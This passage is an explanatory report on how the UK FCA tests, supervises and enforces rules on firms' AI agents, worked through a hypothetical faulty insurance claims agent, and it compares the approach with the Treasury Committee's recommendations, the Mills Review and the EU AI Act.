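Little of what these firms learned is public. The FCA drew on both AI programmes for its October examples of good and poor practice, but its evaluation of AI Live Testing isn't due until the first quarter of 2027.

The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), published before the tests began, gives the fullest account of the difficulties. It covers 67 responses, 52 of them from organisations that the FCA doesn't regulate. Respondents asked whether 90% accuracy was good enough or a firm needed 95%, and whether a model had to match a human or do better. A few pointed out that firms tend to test models individually and then link them in agents, which makes the accuracy question harder. If an agent's task has four steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds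 only about 81% of the time, assuming errors are independent and nothing catches them.

Taking part in the Supercharged Sandbox gives a firm no protection from enforcement. The FCA states that participation does not indicate approval, endorsement or authorisation of a product. Respondents wanted more from AI Live Testing, including "regulatory comfort" and a separation between the tests and ordinary supervision. The FCA recorded these requests without adopting them as policy. A firm should assume that supervisors may learn whatever the testers learn, unless the terms of the test prevent it. Test results could later help the firm show that it took care, but they would count against it if they revealed a fault and the firm launched the agent anyway.

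Written individual guidance offers much better protection. If a firm asks the FCA how a rule applies to its agent and follows the written answer, the FCA will treat the firm as having complied with that rule, provided the facts match those the guidance addressed. They may no longer match if the firm changes the model or gives the agent new powers. The guidance also doesn't bind the courts, so a customer could still sue.

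Most firms will never take part in these programmes. The second Sandbox group had room for about one applicant in ten, so other firms depend on what the FCA publishes. Mills recommends that the AI Lab also build the ability to assess models and systems itself, because the FCA may need an independent view of how they behave. The Lab would share what it learned but would not certify models, so a bank couldn't cite FCA approval to defend its choice of supplier.

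### The policy sprint and continuing assessment

The FCA hasn't yet held its Agentic Policy Sprint, which Albu says is for firms, policymakers and technology providers. The nearest precedent is the AI Sprint of January 2025, a two-day event in London where industry, academics, regulators, technologists and consumer representatives discussed the FCA's approach to AI. The FCA published a summary afterwards. Albu doesn't mention consumer groups for the new sprint, but the FCA would do well to invite them, since consumers may bear the loss when it is unclear who is liable for an agent's mistake.

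A sprint can influence policy, but it can't show whether a particular agent is working properly. To check that, the FCA has promised to keep assessing services that firms deliver through agents as those services change. It has apparently not said how often it will do this or what data it will collect. It usually supervises the largest firms closely and most others through regular data returns, complaints and sector-wide reviews. The FCA may therefore not look at a small lender's agent individually until something goes wrong.

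### From a supervisor's question to a fine

Suppose a home insurer uses an agent to decide 3,000 water damage claims a month, each worth less than £2,000. The agent normally refuses 10% of them, but after an update it refuses 25%. The extra 450 refusals a month are all wrong, and customers begin to complain.

The supervisor would probably start with a phone call or an email. Every authorised firm has to be open and cooperative with the FCA, so the insurer can't ignore the questions. The FCA can also use section 165 of the 2000 Act to require information and documents by a deadline, and knowingly giving it false information is a crime. It might ask for the refusal rate under each version of the model, the tests the insurer ran before the update, the name of whoever approved the update, and the agent's records for 200 refused claims.

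If the insurer's answers don't convince the FCA, it can order a skilled person review under section 166. The skilled person is an outside expert, often from an accountancy or consulting firm, and the insurer normally pays. The expert could ask experienced claims handlers to decide 1,000 of the refused claims again. The Act also requires companies that provide relevant services to the insurer, which should include the agent's supplier, to give the expert reasonable help. This duty could be hard to enforce against a supplier with no UK office.

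The FCA can protect customers without waiting for the review. It can ask the insurer to accept a restriction voluntarily or impose one, immediately if necessary, and the insurer can challenge an imposed restriction before a tribunal. A sensible restriction would let the agent pay claims but not refuse them. The FCA could go further and stop the insurer from selling new policies. Breaking a restriction is serious in itself. Starling Bank agreed in 2021 not to open new accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its financial crime controls, but it opened more than 54,000. The FCA fined it £29 million in 2024, partly for this.

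If the fault lasted three months and the average claim was £800, the insurer owes 1,350 customers a total of £1.08 million in redress, plus interest. The FCA can then require the insurer to find and pay these customers, including those who never complained.

The FCA can also fine the insurer. It often starts with up to 20% of the revenue from the part of the business where the breach occurred, depending on how serious the breach was. If the insurer earns £60 million a year from home insurance and the FCA applies the middle rate of 10%, the starting figure is £6 million. The FCA can raise or lower this, for example because the insurer hid the problem or reported it quickly. Without such changes, a 30% discount for settling early would reduce the fine to £4.2 million. The FCA can also act against individuals, including the senior managers responsible. If the insurer contests the fine, people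 who weren't involved in the investigation must make the FCA's decision, and the insurer can then refer the case to the tribunal.

### The $444 billion typing error

As of early December 2026, the FCA had apparently published no enforcement case about an AI agent. It could still be investigating one without the public knowing, because it normally names an authorised firm under investigation only in exceptional circumstances.

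The case of Citigroup's London trading business suggests how the FCA might use existing rules. On 2 May 2022 a trader there meant to sell $58 million of shares, but an input error created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell shares in portions over the day, which had sold $1.4 billion of them on European exchanges by the time the trader cancelled the order. In 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it a further £33.9 million.

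The algorithm did what its designers intended, so the FCA's case was about the controls around it. The firm had no hard block to reject the whole order. The trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all its alerts, and staff monitoring trading were slow to escalate the problem. A bank could easily repeat all three failings with an agent that moves customers' savings.

The FCA relied partly on a specific rule about algorithmic trading, which wouldn't apply to a savings agent. But it also found breaches of two general principles that apply to retail banks as well as trading firms. They require a firm to act with skill, care and diligence, and to take reasonable care to organise and control its affairs. The comparison isn't perfect, because a person made the original mistake, while an agent could make one without any human error at the time. That would probably make the missing block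 more important.

The fines came two years after the error. At that pace, if an agent fails in December 2026, firms might not read the first full decision about it until the end of 2028.

### The FCA's own agents

The FCA wants to use agents itself to find problems sooner. In October it said it planned to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervisory work, analyses what firms are doing and intervenes more quickly, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*.

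Wholesale markets, where financial institutions trade with one another, look likely to come first. The FCA has a great deal of data on them. In June its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, put the volume at a billion rows a day (FCA). EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows* (2026) reports that Jessica Rusu described tools for supervising the transaction reports of about 9,000 smaller firms, including an agent that would act as a "first responder" in those markets. She expects the automation to free supervisors for harder cases.

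Three days later, Rathi described a broader role for agents. In a draft speech covered in EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026), he said they could review cases, combine firms' returns with other intelligence, and point out gaps to staff. He gave no timetable. Human specialists would still judge possible market manipulation by AI and risks to the wider financial system.

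This is close to the "agentic supervisory model" that Mills recommended in July. One of his reasons is efficiency, since agents could sort firms' submissions, compare evidence with the FCA's expectations and draft requests for information. His other, stronger reason is that supervisors mostly look at one firm at a time, and some problems are visible only across many firms.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose 20 insurers use the same claims model, each handles 500 claims a month, and an update raises the refusal rate from 10% to 11%. Each insurer would expect 55 refusals a month instead of 50, which is well within normal monthly variation. Across all 20, refusals would rise from 1,000 to 1,100, and chance alone would produce a rise that large only about once in 2,300 months. The FCA could therefore detect the fault in the first month from the combined figures, even though no single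 insurer would have good reason to suspect one.

To do this, the FCA would need timely data from firms in a common format. Mills expects larger firms to manage this sooner, perhaps with their own agents responding to the FCA's agents, and smaller firms to need simpler systems or more time. A-Team Insight adds that firms and the FCA would have to agree on what the data means, and that there would have to be rules on what an FCA agent could request or infer. It also warns of false alarms. If the FCA checked 10,000 measures a month using the alarm threshold from the insurance example, it would get about four false alarms a month, and each could lead to burdensome questions for firms that had done nothing wrong. Mills wants the FCA to set its thresholds so that closer monitoring doesn't discourage reasonable risk-taking.

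His main condition is that people decide when to intervene and when to take enforcement action. On his autonomy spectrum, the FCA's systems could at most prepare an action for a supervisor to approve. Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation* reports that the FCA's 2026/27 work programme also keeps human decision-making at the centre of regulatory action.

How well the condition works depends on how carefully supervisors review what they sign. If an agent gives a supervisor a well-written case file and a drafted restriction, the supervisor may approve it as readily as a tired bank employee approves the six-hundredth payment of the day. Mills says the FCA's own use of AI should meet the standards it expects of firms, so an insurer that receives such a restriction could fairly ask what the supervisor read before signing it.

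## Are the existing rules enough, or does AI need its own?

The FCA has no rulebook for AI and has said repeatedly that it won't write one. The Treasury Committee, its main critic in Parliament, hasn't demanded one either, but it wants the FCA to explain how the existing rules apply to AI in enough detail for firms to act on. So they disagree mostly about how much detail the FCA should give. AI also causes some problems that explaining the existing rules wouldn't solve.

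### From an open question to a promise

In October 2022 the FCA and the Bank of England published a discussion paper that, according to Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution*, invited comment on AI's risks and benefits and on possible ways to regulate it. The regulators asked whether clarifying their existing rules would be enough and whether they needed a legal definition of AI. Breeden recalls that many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely, but that some wanted live guidance or examples of best practice because the technology was changing quickly.

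OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks after the paper came out, and the consultation closed in February 2023. Respondents therefore had little reason to think about agents that move customers' money. Their answers are good evidence about credit scoring and fraud detection but much weaker evidence about agents.

The regulators' feedback statement of October 2023 summarised 54 responses and made no proposals. Most respondents opposed a legal definition of AI, partly because it would soon be out of date. The Prudential Regulation Authority had gone a little further in May 2023, when it issued principles for banks on managing the risks of their models. These apply to all kinds of models but deliberately include factors that matter for AI.

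The FCA gave its first detailed answer in the AI Update of April 2024. The government had asked regulators to apply five principles to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. The FCA matched each principle to rules it already had, such as fairness to the Consumer Duty and accountability to the Senior Managers Regime. The update identified the relevant rules but did not explain what they required of a particular system.

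The FCA turned this position into a promise in January 2025, when its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, wrote to the Prime Minister about supporting economic growth and committed the FCA to avoiding additional requirements on firms that use AI. The government welcomed the commitment in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services*. In September 2025 the FCA repeated the promise on a web page about its approach to AI and published its plans for AI Live Testing. That year it also began offering practical help, working alongside firms as they tested their systems.

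By June 2026 the FCA had accepted that firms needed more explanation. It said it would publish examples of good and poor practice on governance, model testing, fairness to customers and explainability, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FCA Outlines AI Strategy Shaped by Industry Engagement* (2026). It again ruled out new AI regulations. Alex Smith, the FCA's head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, wrote that the publication had to be based on the latest examples, the trade news outlet FOW (2026) reported. The FCA invited firms to submit examples through an online survey called the AI Input Zone.

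Later that month Rathi said the pace of AI was making the FCA focus more on competition, collaboration and system-wide risks. Financial Institutions News' *FCA speaks on regulation in the age of AI* notes that he didn't change the FCA's earlier stance on rules. The Mills Review followed in July and also left the main rules unchanged. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime to stay as they were, with some clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

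### The case for general rules

A rule about outcomes sets the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the method. The lender whose agent wrongly refused 400 requests for help probably broke a rule that requires forbearance and due consideration. That rule does not mention AI, and it would apply in the same way if tired employees had refused the same customers, who would have been just as badly off.

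A special rule for AI would also have to define what counts as AI. Lenders have used statistical credit scores for decades, and it is not obvious whether an old scoring formula would qualify. If it did, the lender would have to redo the paperwork for a system that has worked for years. Excluding such formulas would let another lender avoid the rule by choosing a simpler model, even one that treated customers worse.

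The FCA's other argument against AI-specific rules is that AI changes too quickly. When Rathi ruled them out in December 2025, he said the technology changes "every three to six months", according to BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025). The Consumer Duty took effect 26 months after the FCA first consulted on it. On Rathi's figures, AI would change at least four times before a rule of similar size took effect.

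The requirements on strong customer authentication are an example of detailed rules that have become outdated, because they were written for payments made by a person. The government now plans to remove them from legislation so that the FCA can write more flexible ones.

But detailed rules can last if they describe the controls a firm needs rather than the technology it uses. For example, the algorithmic trading rules have required order limits and an off switch since 2018, and these would make just as much sense for a trading agent built on a language model.

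The FCA could write a similar rule for agents that move retail customers' money, for example one requiring a payment limit that the model can't override and an off switch that the firm has tested. The rule wouldn't need to define AI, because it could apply to any system that chooses a payee or an amount without a person's approval. (Without careful drafting, it might also cover ordinary credit card direct debits, where the amount changes every month.) Rathi's argument about speed is therefore stronger against rules for particular models than against rules for particular actions.

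### What the Treasury Committee asked for

The Treasury Committee published its report on AI in financial services on 20 January 2026. It accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It made three main recommendations:

- By the end of 2026, the FCA should publish comprehensive, practical guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI. The guidance should also cover accountability, including the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.
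- The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests specific to AI, to prepare firms for market shocks that AI causes.
- By the end of 2026, the Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties.

For a senior manager, the most important phrase is "level of assurance", which means how much checking is enough. A lending director already knows that she must take reasonable steps to control an agent, but she doesn't know whether reading 50 of its decisions a month would count as reasonable.

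The Committee published the three replies on 16 April. All three bodies rejected the "wait and see" label and stressed that existing rules already apply to AI (Wiles, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026). The FCA pointed to its 2024 AI Update, its Supercharged Sandbox and the Mills Review, which was then under way. It also welcomed the government's plan to bring AI chatbots within the Online Safety Act (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The FCA evidently doesn't oppose all new legislation on AI, although Ofcom enforces that Act.

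The Bank gave the fullest answer on stress tests. Breeden agreed that they were valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI. She said the Bank was studying a range of AI scenarios to inform its wider stress testing and adding others to its cyber and operational tests. It was also working with other countries on simulations to find out when trading agents might all buy or sell together. The Treasury said it expected to make its first decisions on critical third parties during the year. It has since designated the large cloud providers but no company that mainly develops AI models, so it has only partly carried out that recommendation.

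The regulators had done more than the "wait and see" label suggests. They had run surveys, roundtables, a sandbox and live tests, and the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. But the label is fair in one respect, because Breeden wrote that the Bank "will not hesitate to act when justified" without saying what evidence would justify action.

### Have the autumn publications met the request?

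The FCA beat the Committee's deadline, with its examples of good and poor practice in October and its page on agents in November.

The two publications meet much of the request on consumer protection. The October examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, according to the Latham & Watkins summary on LawFuel. In November the FCA applied the Duty to agents and raised practical problems, such as how a firm can tell what a customer's agent may do. The examples are also useful on suppliers. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports a warning that firms could depend too much on the companies that supply their AI.

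They do much less for senior managers. The fullest account of the November page, by Albu, mentions no minimum standard of checking, so the director who reads 50 decisions a month still doesn't know whether that is enough. One lawyer has already complained that the October findings do little to clarify what the FCA expects.

The result is not comprehensive. To work out what is expected of it, a firm has to read the 2024 AI Update, the 2025 approach page, the October examples, the November page and the rules themselves. A large bank has a legal department to do this, but a mortgage broker with 12 staff may buy whatever its software supplier says is compliant, which is the kind of overreliance the FCA warned about.

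Examples of good practice can also come to work like rules, even if nobody intended it. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects the FCA's view of good practice to influence what supervisors ask, even without detailed rules, and to become a reference point for boards and compliance teams. The FCA can publish an example without the consultation and cost-benefit analysis that a rule normally needs. Firms that oppose AI rules as too rigid could therefore end up with a standard that is nearly as demanding and that they had no chance to comment on.

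This matters in practice because the FCA may soon get tougher. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports warnings from lawyers that supervision and enforcement will follow failings the regulator has detected at more than 200 firms. If they are right, the existing rules have some force. But a firm that faces a penalty will argue that it was never told what the rules required, and how well the FCA has explained them will affect how convincing that argument is.

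### What industry and consumer bodies want

Trade and professional bodies mostly agree with the FCA on new rules and with the Committee on guidance. The *Response to the Treasury Committee call for evidence* (2025) from UK Finance, the banking trade body, supported an approach based on guidance and outcomes and led by the existing authorities. Matthew Connell of the Personal Finance Society, a professional body for financial advisers, welcomed the Committee's report but said good governance could deal with the risks "without the need for AI-specific regulation" (PFS). He pointed to the same five government principles the FCA used in its 2024 AI Update.

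The law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote TheCityUK's response to the Mills Review after interviewing banks, investment platforms, insurers and wealth managers (TheCityUK). The firms it interviewed were split over scenario-based examples. A firm with a strong legal team may well prefer a vague rule that it can interpret for itself, while a smaller competitor would probably prefer a clear answer.

These bodies all represent people who would have to comply with new rules and pay for them, so their opposition is not surprising. Their request for clearer guidance is more informative, because detailed guidance can also burden their members.

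Which? wants the FCA to count low AI literacy as a source of vulnerability. The FCA could do this by amending its existing guidance, without a rule about AI. Consumers surveyed for the Mills Review put clear protection first, but an existing rule that they knew about might satisfy them as well as a new one.

### Mills in the middle

Mills concludes that the overall framework "remains sound". His review drew many requests for clarity, through 140 written submissions and meetings, but he reports that respondents did not want to change the system. As with senior managers and the Consumer Duty, he finds that the framework works best where a person decides and comes under strain as AI prepares or takes actions. Freshfields highlights his statement that AI becomes more significant when it moves "from supporting action to taking action".

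He calls the framework a "credible foundation" but expects that mismatches could emerge as AI becomes more autonomous, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. He is most concerned about the system as a whole, because agents at many firms could together cause harm even if no firm broke a rule. Better guidance on the Consumer Duty would not help much with this risk.

Mills sees no need for the FCA to "rush to write rules", but he wants it to speed up the groundwork. He makes seven recommendations, none of them for an AI rulebook. The last is for a trusted public-interest AI service to help people manage money, so he sees a role for public bodies in providing AI as well as regulating it.

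His verdict deserves some caution. Mills was a senior FCA executive, and he writes that he was proud to help build the regulator's outcomes-based approach through the Consumer Duty. He may be right that the approach works, but he is partly judging his own work. His verdict also covers only part of the financial system, because the paper that opened his inquiry, the FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, excluded wholesale markets except where they affect retail ones.

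Firms' current use of agents supports his view. Only about two of the 105 firms in the regulators' 2026 survey had agents that acted with limited human involvement, so the autonomy he thinks strains the rules most is still rare. The Bank reached a similar view in April, when Breeden wrote that the use of advanced AI did not yet present a systemic risk but that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly".

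That makes it reasonable for the FCA not to have written rules for fully autonomous agents in 2026, but it's less reassuring about 2028. The regulators run their survey only every two years, and METR's measurements suggest that models can improve a lot in that time. Suppose the next survey, in October 2028, shows that a third of firms let agents act alone. If the FCA then began writing new rules and took as long as it did with the Consumer Duty, they would take effect in December 2030.

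Mills recommends closer monitoring but sets no threshold at which the FCA should act. The FCA could set one now. For example, it could ask the 50 largest retail firms every quarter how many payments, refusals and account changes their agents made without a person's approval, and publish the level at which it would start consulting on new rules. Firms would then know what to expect, and the Committee would find it harder to say that the regulator was just waiting.

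The survey also leaves out customers' agents. A bank may closely control its own agents and still receive payments from agents that it didn't choose and can't test. The government has already conceded that the existing payment rules may not be enough for customers' agents. The low level of autonomy inside firms is no reason to delay changing those rules.

### The European Union's list

The European Union wrote a law specifically about AI. Its AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and places the strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Two of these are in retail finance: assessing whether a person is creditworthy, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Companies that build such systems must manage their risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Lenders and insurers that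 use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, more than six and a half years before lenders are due to start complying, which supports the FCA's argument about time.

The list is also dated. The Act would probably not classify as high-risk the savings agent that pushed 2,000 customers into overdraft, the agent that released fraudulent payments, or the one that refused home insurance claims. EU financial rules would still apply to them, as UK rules do in the UK. A lender in Dublin will eventually have a clearer checklist for its credit model than a lender in London, but not a clearer one for an agent that moves money between accounts.

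The EU's approach has the advantage of regulating suppliers directly. From December 2027, a company that sells a credit model to EU lenders will have to give them instructions that explain how accurate the model is, where it may fail and how people should oversee it. The FCA can tell a UK lender to find out this information, but in most cases it can't order the supplier to provide it. A small lender that can't negotiate for it may get it only if the supplier also sells to the EU and sends every customer the same documents.
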